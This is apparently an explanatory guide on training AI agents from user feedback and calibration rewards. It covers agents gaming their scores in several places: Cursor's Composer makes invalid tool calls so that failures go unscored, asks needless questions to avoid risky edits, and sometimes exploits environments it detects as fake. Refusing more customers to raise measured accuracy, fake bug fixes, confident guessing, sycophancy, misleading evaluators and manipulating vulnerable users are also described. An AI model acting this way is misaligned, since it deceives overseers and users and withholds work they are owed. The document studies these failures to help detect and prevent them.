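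An agent that trains on these checks can raise its score by refusing more people. Suppose it approves only the 200 requests it is surest of, 10 of them wrongly. Its measured accuracy rises to 95%, but it refuses 410 of the 600 customers who deserved a refund, and its true accuracy falls to 58%.

Complaints from refused customers would help a little, but customers who complain probably differ from those who give up, so the agent would mostly learn which refusals provoke complaints.

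### How the gaps arise

The refund agent has the simplest kind of gap, in which a rejected option produces no outcome. This is case C in Hogarth and colleagues' framework, where the learning setting lacks part of the target setting.

An agent can also stop getting feedback on an option after a few unlucky results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, analyzed this hot stove effect, in which a learner drops a good option after a bad experience. Suppose an agent can search a company's records with a new tool that works 70% of the time or an old one that works 60% of the time. If it abandons the new tool after one failure, it has a 66% chance of giving up the better tool within three uses. But an agent that overrates a tool corrects its mistake, because it keeps using the tool and soon sees it fail.

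Denrell and March conclude that this kind of learning is biased against risky and new options. Slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory all reduce the bias, but they also make the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad. An agent that keeps a perfect log and acts on it immediately is therefore more exposed to the hot stove effect than a forgetful one.

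The learner doesn't have to give up an option completely. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners who merely use an option less when they think it is worse. Suppose a tool works half the time. An agent that sees it succeed on the first try uses it nine more times, while an agent that sees it fail uses it only once more. Their average estimates of its success rate are

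$$\frac{1 + 4.5}{10} = 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 + 0.5}{2} = 0.25$$

Half of all agents start with a success and half with a failure, so their estimates of the success rate average 40% instead of 50%, even though every recorded result was accurate. This is still case C, but what is missing depends on the agent's own history.

In another version of case C, the agent sees an outcome but only up to a limit. Statisticians call such observations censored. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who notice when an employee falls short but not how much more the employee could have done. In the simulated wholesale business described earlier, sales figures understated demand whenever a shelf was empty. Software timeouts often censor data too. If an agent stops every database query after 30 seconds, queries that would have taken 10, 20 and 90 seconds are logged as 10, 20 and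 30, so their average appears to be 20 seconds instead of 40.

An agent can also make its own prediction come true, which is a systematic distortion (case E). Suppose a support agent flags 100 customers at random as likely to cancel and moves them to a slower queue. Normally 10% of customers cancel, but slow service raises this to 30%. In the log, flagged customers cancel three times as often as the rest, so the flags look well chosen. The distortion can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If an agent correctly predicts a server crash and restarts the server in time, no crash occurs and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

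Finally, the users or tasks may change after the agent has learned. If only the hard requests remain, the new setting is a part of the old one, which is case D. If new kinds of request also arrive, the agent has missing cases as well as outdated ones, which Hogarth and colleagues place under case E. For example, a coding agent might learn from experienced developers who reject its careless edits, then move to beginners who accept nearly everything. It will get fewer objections even if its edits have not improved.

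### People who learn only from what they choose

Psychologists have tested how people learn when their own choices determine what they see. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to harvest honey from cartoon bees. The bees differed in their legs, wings and body pattern, and a bee was dangerous only if it had the bad version of two specific features. Participants earned one point for approaching a safe bee, lost three for approaching a dangerous one, and earned nothing for avoiding a bee.

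Some participants learned after every decision whether the bee was dangerous, while others learned this only when they approached it. After 96 practice rounds, everyone made 16 more decisions without feedback, and the researchers checked which rule these decisions followed.

| Feedback and order of the bees | Found the correct two-feature rule | Settled on a one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| After every decision, random order | 72% | 5.3% |
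| Only after approaching, random order | 48% | 21.3% |
| After every decision, misleading early order | 72% | 8% |
| Only after approaching, misleading early order | 40% | 42.7% |

The misleading order made a single feature look decisive in the first rounds. A person might meet dangerous dotted bees before any safe dotted ones. Someone who then avoids all dotted bees never gets stung again and never learns that many of them were safe. With feedback after every decision, most people recovered from the misleading start. Without it, twice as many people settled on a one-feature rule as when the order was random. Each group had only about 75 people, so the estimates are rough, but the effect of the misleading order appeared again in a second experiment with abstract images.

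Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, introducing every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one. This did not help more people find the correct rule in either experiment. A carefully chosen set of first tasks may therefore do little to protect an agent that afterwards sees only the results of its own choices.

An earlier study shows that which results are missing matters more than how many. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) gave 101 people a similar task. In the final test, those who had received full feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had received feedback only after approaching a hive. The second group also thought that 35.8% of the hives were dangerous, when 25% were. The full-feedback group estimated 28.2%, though the difference between the two groups' estimates was only marginally significant.

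Before running the experiment, Rich and Gureckis simulated a similar task with a model of how people learn categories. The simulated learner became biased when it got feedback only on what it approached, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen cases. This is a strong argument for reviewing a random sample of the cases an agent never sees. The bias also disappeared when the researchers stopped the learner from narrowing its attention to fewer features. So the bias requires both a gap in the feedback and a learner that favors simple rules. A language model may not narrow its attention as the people in the experiment did, but any learner with the same gap in feedback would lack the same evidence.

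Selective feedback does not always do harm. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that people performed no worse after learning from it. Participants used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they didn't see. This works well if that knowledge is right, but if it is wrong, the learner treats its own guesses as evidence, which Rich and Gureckis expect to make the trap worse. An agent does the same if it writes "refused a fraudulent claim" in its memory when it knows only that it refused a claim. The note should record the outcome as unknown.

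Missing outcomes can also inflate confidence. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, 18 people chose between options and rated how likely they were to be right. When choosing between gains, they overestimated their accuracy by 14.0 percentage points if they saw only the result of the option they picked, and by 2.5 points if they also saw the result of the other option. When trying to avoid losses, they were barely overconfident even if they saw only the result of their own choice.

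### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor has published the most detailed public account of an agent that learns from its users in production, meaning in real use by customers. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

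$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement. But as ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* points out, a model can raise its acceptance rate just by leaving out its weakest suggestions, and nobody knows whether users would have accepted the ones it withheld.

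Tab's reward allows a hot stove effect. Suppose users would accept 40% of suggestions in some unusual programming language, but after a bad start the model behaves as if they would accept 20%. It makes no suggestions, receives a reward of 0 and gets no evidence that it is wrong. Training includes some randomness, so the model will still occasionally make a suggestion there, but the mistake lasts longer as those attempts become rarer.

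Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
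3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to catch anything that has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and the cycle starts again.

The speed keeps the data close to on-policy (produced by the model being trained), which largely avoids the problem of old logs that record choices the new model wouldn't make. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

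Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and an A/B test is better evidence than a comparison of one month with the next. But the gains in quality are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Each measure can also improve when the agent hasn't. An agent that avoids risky edits will have more of its edits kept, and one that does less work will finish sooner. A user who gives up on the product sends no dissatisfied messages.

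### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During training, Composer's reward came from users' responses and depended partly on the edits the model made. The model learned two ways to keep its failures from affecting that reward.

The first involved tool calls. An agent's request to read a file or run a command must follow a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid request, which is a natural way to clean data. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it.

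Training can encourage broken calls even when it never scores them. The likely explanation is that most valid attempts at hard tasks get a bad score, so training makes them less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, other outputs become more probable, including broken calls.

Data that leaves out broken tool calls can make an agent look better when it has become worse. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 700 easy tasks and 20% of 300 hard ones, which is 690 tasks in all, or 69%. If it starts breaking its tool calls on every hard task, those 300 tasks disappear from the data. The recorded success rate rises to 90%, although the agent now solves only 630 tasks. Cursor fixed this problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

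The second way was to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Composer learned to do this because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. If Cursor had scored edits the way it scored Tab's suggestions, an edit with a 15% chance of success would have earned an average reward of -0.10, while a question would have earned a reward of 0.

This was harder to correct because asking is often right, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed, so however many questions the model had already asked, another could still be safer than an edit. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilize that share.

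In both failures, the agent's choice determined whether its work on the task was scored. The same structure appears in the other examples:

| Agent's choice | What the feedback contains | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a refund | Nothing | Whether the customer deserved it |
| Show no suggestion | A score of 0 | Whether the user would have accepted one |
| Make a broken tool call | Nothing, until Cursor changed the rule | Whether a valid attempt would have worked |
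| Ask instead of editing | No penalty for a bad edit | Whether the edit would have been good |

Before training starts, an auditor can look for the ways a task can end without feedback, including refusals, questions, errors, timeouts and handing the task to a person. The share of tasks that end in each of these ways deserves as much attention as the score. If one of these shares rises along with the score, the entire improvement may come from tasks that are no longer scored.

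### Whether users make cheating harder

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in production, because every step from collecting data to calculating the reward gives the model something to exploit. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with there. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in production people are trying to finish their work and will object, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report.

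This argument is partly right. A simulated task has no user who wants the work done, and flaws in its tests remain until an engineer finds them. In deployment, a trick that ruins the work of thousands of developers will annoy many of them. The argument is strongest for errors that users notice quickly and act on, such as code that won't run.

The two failures give it only limited support. Cursor credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with catching the excess of questions. Users presumably disliked both habits, but the reward didn't reflect that dislike strongly enough to prevent either one. Cursor's claim that a higher reward means a better model also holds only if the reward captures what users want, and a hack shows that it doesn't.

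A rough calculation shows when users' reactions are enough. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult bug works 40% of the time. A fake fix never works but hides the symptom. The agent earns 1 if the user seems content and loses 1 if the user objects. Users notice every failed honest attempt, because the bug is still visible, but they notice a fake fix only with probability $q$. The average rewards are

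$$\text{honest: } 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 \qquad \text{fake: } (1 - q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

If users notice 20% of the fakes, a fake earns an average reward of 0.6, and training strongly favors faking. Honest work earns more only if users notice over 60% of the fakes. The threshold is that high because honest work earns little reward on hard tasks.

Errors that appear late are even less likely to affect training. Most of Composer's interactions are short, and the feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. In the earlier example of the shop that charged customers twice, the fault appeared after five months. At one version every five hours, Cursor could have released more than 700 versions in that time, all trained on data in which the edit looked fine.

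Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background and users to check in every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose some errors that a quick look would miss, but not a security hole that the user has no reason to look for.

### Simulated and production settings

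A simulation can provide some of this missing feedback, because its designers know or can calculate the outcome of every choice. A refund simulator, for example, could score refusals as easily as approvals, but only for the kinds of customers its designers had thought of.

| | Simulation | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Those the designers built | Those users bring, including odd ones |
| Outcomes | Several scored attempts at the same task | Usually one attempt, scored only if something reveals the result |
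| Users | Absent or imitated | Real |
| Who bears the mistakes | Nobody | Customers |

The computer is the easiest part of a simulation to make realistic. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues consider coding well suited to simulation because a copy of the software environment can be very faithful. The user is much harder to imitate, and a model that plays the user introduces its own errors. Training on real users removes that source of error, which is the best argument for Cursor's approach.

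Even the software side of a simulation can be faulty. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, warns that carelessly built environments may never run the intended tests. It also reports that agents overfit to a fixed harness, so the model's developers trained with several. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said the model sometimes works out that an environment is fake and tries tricks there to get a better reward. Behavior in such an environment, good or bad, is weak evidence of how the model will behave in production.

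How much a realistic simulation matters depends on whether skills learned in one setting carry over to another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The results for the larger model, with 7 billion weights, were:

| Trained in | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
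|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | 28.59 | 86.50 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | 31.19 | 46.12 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | 33.63 | 80.88 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 26.56 | 92.00 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | 67.00 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

The larger model gained about 41 points on average where it trained and 3.44 elsewhere, and the smaller model gained an average of 3.32 elsewhere. But within one environment, learning carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A deployer could easily conclude from a result like that that the agent had become better at its job in general.

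Training transferred better between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points, apparently because the model learned to write better searches and pick out the relevant details. But training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's dependence on BabyAI's list of available actions, which appears at every step and which WebShop doesn't provide. An agent trained in a simulator that offers only valid refund codes could fail in the same way when it has to find the code itself.

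Training in several environments helped, with little loss of earlier skills. The larger model, trained in WebShop and then TextCraft, scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.88 it scored after training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86. But training in more environments didn't cancel the effect of a bad one. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0.

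Xi and colleagues also had a language model classify the trained agents' failures. In each setting, it attributed more than 10% of failures to confirmation bias, in which the agent stuck to its first idea without checking it against the feedback. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that training makes agents overconfident. But the classification covers only trained agents, so it can't show whether they were less overconfident before training.

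These were small, older models, each trained in a narrow setting. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a much larger coding agent across about 120,000 environments and finds that the gains extended to other types of task. The two studies differ in both model size and variety of environments, so it isn't clear which explains the better transfer. The main insight of Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is that developers should scale up training while keeping it close to the intended use.

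A close match between training and deployment has to include the users as well as the software. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Production data makes this possible because it comes from the users the agent will serve. But an agent that has learned one company's habits has no feedback from the next company, no matter how many interactions it has logged. Before moving the agent, the deployer should run it with and without that training on the new company's tasks, and count refusals, questions and errors as well as successes.

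## Check whether confident wrong answers are rewarded

An agent that is unsure of an answer can give it anyway or admit that it doesn't know. Training reinforces whichever response is rewarded more, so a deployer needs to know how the feedback scores each. Feedback can favor confident errors by ignoring confidence, so that guessing is never penalized, or by rewarding people's approval, which a wrong answer can win by sounding right.

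### Why guessing pays

Suppose a support agent has a 60% chance of answering a billing question correctly. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Answering then scores 0.6 on average, so the agent does better by answering than by saying "I don't know." This would be true even if its chance of being right were 1%.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and $p$ is the probability of being right, answering earns on average

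$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$, so $t$ is the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points. The support agent would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
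|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula but misprints the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2. Anyone who copies that figure will get an agent that answers when it is at least 67% confident.

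The same thing happens in the group-based training described earlier. Suppose an agent attempts a hard question five times. It guesses three times, once correctly, and abstains twice.

| Attempt | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, penalty 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +2.00 | 1 | +1.20 |
| Wrong guess (two attempts) | 0 | −0.50 | −3 | −1.20 |
| "I don't know" (two attempts) | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.60 |

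Without the penalty, training discourages the honest abstentions as much as the wrong guesses, and the three guesses have an average advantage of +0.33. The penalty lowers that average to −0.40, and training then reinforces abstaining.

A company can work out the penalty from its own costs. If a correct automatic answer saves $6 of staff time and a wrong one costs $18 to fix, the penalty for a wrong answer should be three times the reward for a correct one. Kalai and colleagues consider such penalties impractical for public benchmarks, because the harm from an error depends on the application and the users. This matters much less for a company with one application and known costs.

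Penalties can also make an agent too cautious, as when Cursor's Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits. So deployers who add a penalty should give the agent tasks they know it can do and count how often it declines them.

### Exams that give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

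Later training should correct this, but developers choose between models and methods largely by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". People who bluff through exams learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers keep giving models exams. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to bluff, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails.

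A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered the questions normally and again with a safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Share right, ordinary | Share right, safeguard | Right minus wrong, ordinary | Right minus wrong, safeguard |
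|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A company that compares agents by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard for all four models.

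Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the question, a method they call an open rubric. When the stated penalty for an error equaled the reward for a right answer, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling an agent the penalty for errors therefore helps and takes almost no effort, but it isn't enough when the penalty is high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

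The experiment shows which measures would favor a cautious model. It doesn't show that benchmark scoring caused these models to guess. That claim is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives. Users rarely say how sure an agent should be before answering, so a deployed agent will often have to infer the stakes.

### Why the Brier score favors the true probability

A penalty teaches an agent when to answer. A deployer may also want a number, so that the harness can pass doubtful cases to a person. The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to evaluate forecasts, charges an agent for the squared gap between its stated confidence $q$ and the result $a$, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If its real chance of being right is $p$, the average charge is

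$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The agent's stated confidence doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is smallest when $q = p$. An agent with a 60% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it claims 60%, 0.33 if it claims 90% and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

Squaring the gap between confidence and result matters because the agent would otherwise learn to exaggerate. Without squaring, the same agent would get an average penalty of 0.48 for claiming 60% confidence and 0.40 for claiming 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if stating the true probability is the best policy.

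The Brier score alone has a loophole. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer and claims 0% confidence pays nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the ordinary reward for being right:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

An honest agent now earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the agent gains by finding the answer most likely to be right, while a deliberate error earns 0. Some other proper scores would not work in place of the Brier score. With a logarithmic charge, for example, an honest agent with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than it would earn from a deliberate error.

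Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The ranking column gives the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were random.

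| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

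The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary training hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA, the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. A 63% success rate with a calibration error of 0.37 implies that the model claimed near-certainty about everything, and that its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, where accuracy barely rose, calibration did get worse. An evaluator who looks only at calibration error on the training task could miss both problems.

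Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A company that can't retrain its agent could get much of the benefit from the second model. Neither method solved the problem on unfamiliar tasks, where the average gap was still large, at 21 points.

The confidence is also only as good as the verifier. An agent trained this way learns the probability that its work will pass:

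$$q = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The model judge described earlier accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. An agent trained on its verdicts would learn to report 44% confidence on questions it gets right 20% of the time, and its training scores would still show perfect calibration.

### Confidence over many steps

Most of this evidence concerns single questions. An agent that is 95% likely to get each of 20 steps right has a 36% chance of getting them all right, if the errors are independent and it can't recover from any. So its confidence can be accurate at every step and still mislead anyone who reads it as the chance that the whole task will succeed.

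In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines on average. Agents then estimated the chance that the finished work was correct.

| Model family | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Before starting, Gemini agents estimated their chance of success at 99% on average, which is useless for deciding which tasks to hand to a person. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates on successful tasks were below 30%. The tests may have rejected some good patches, but that seems unlikely to fully explain gaps of 34 to 55 points.

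Training can reduce the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asked an agent for its confidence at each step of household tasks in ALFWorld and scored each estimate against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule. The outcome labels came from the repeated attempts that group-based training already scores. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

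The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company could therefore use its estimates of success to decide at the start which tasks to give to people, but should not yet rely on them to stop a run that is going wrong.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends Damani and colleagues' reward to agents that use tools and finds that confidence can collapse when the rewards for right and wrong runs overlap. The formula suggests how. At stated confidence $q$, the difference between being right and being wrong is

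$$[1-(1-q)^2] - [-q^2] = 2q$$

An agent that claims 90% confidence earns 1.8 more for being right than for being wrong, while one that claims 10% earns 0.2 more. On hard tasks, the agent may learn to claim very low confidence and then have little reason to improve. The paper's remedy keeps a fixed gap between the rewards for right and wrong runs.

Labels for agents are hard to collect, because each one requires a complete run and often a person to judge it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore trains a separate calibrator on how the agent's confidence changes over a run, without changing the agent itself. It reports that the calibrator works on new tasks without retraining. That would help a company with few labeled runs, though the company should first check the claim on its own tasks.

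### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. The October figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

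| Model | Month in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Accuracy and guessing can rise together. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly, up from 48% for Argon, but it also gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 2 for Argon. Which is preferable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, Carbon would score about 44 points per 100 questions and Argon 42. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, Carbon would score about 16 and Argon 29.

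We can't tell from these rates which training signal produced them, because the models differ in their data, size and instructions as well as their rewards, and Artificial Analysis tested the OpenAI models at maximum reasoning effort. The rates also don't measure how an agent behaves when it can look things up. They do show that a leading model can have a low rate, and that a newer version of a model isn't necessarily more likely to answer "I don't know".

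### When approval replaces correctness

A penalty for errors works only if someone knows which answers are wrong. Many deployment environments instead record whether the user liked the answer, and users may like a wrong one.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

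The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. Nobody has published a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

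A small change in the weight of a reward signal can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward is 0.7 for an honest reply and 0.5 for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.4 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
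| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training favors honesty at 20% but flattery at 30%, even though the main reward still scores the honest reply higher and counts for more than twice as much as the other reward.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it could miss sycophancy in much the same way as the new reward. Some expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because the other results were positive and the testers' objections were subjective, and later called this the wrong decision.

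By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the longer account, it committed to several changes in how it approves a release:

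- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems with behavior, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even when user tests looked good.
- Expert testers' judgments would count for more.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

These changes concern how OpenAI checks a model, and most would help regardless of the reward used. The account doesn't say that OpenAI stopped using thumbs ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

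### Evaluators who miss errors

Training on human judgments can make a model's errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. They accepted more of the models' answers after training, though the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which they approved incorrect answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

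In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. An average rating, or a random check of a few dozen conversations, would probably not reveal this.

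The GPT-4o episode supports the general concern with evidence from real users, although it involved agreeing with people rather than disguising wrong answers, and OpenAI didn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users. According to later research cited in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), RLHF can amplify sycophancy when the people who supplied the preferences were biased. So RLHF doesn't necessarily produce flattery, but it can strengthen whatever leaning the ratings contain.

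Wu tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. After four of each person's twenty comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to explain why they chose it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Some explained in detail why the answer they had rejected was better.

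The result undermines the common safeguard of asking raters for reasons and trusting the ratings that come with good ones. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because people saw only one answer on the second page and had no reason to expect a trick. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from chance, which suggests that many of these pairs were close calls.

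Model judges had a different weakness from human judges. Nine of the fifteen models Wu tested almost always rejected a false claim that they had chosen the other answer, but several apparently relied on their earlier explanation to do so. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when its explanation was in the context and 51.7% when it had given only a choice. When openly pressured to change their answers, thirteen of the models did so in a median of 91.4% of cases. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so a company should repeat the test on the judge it uses.

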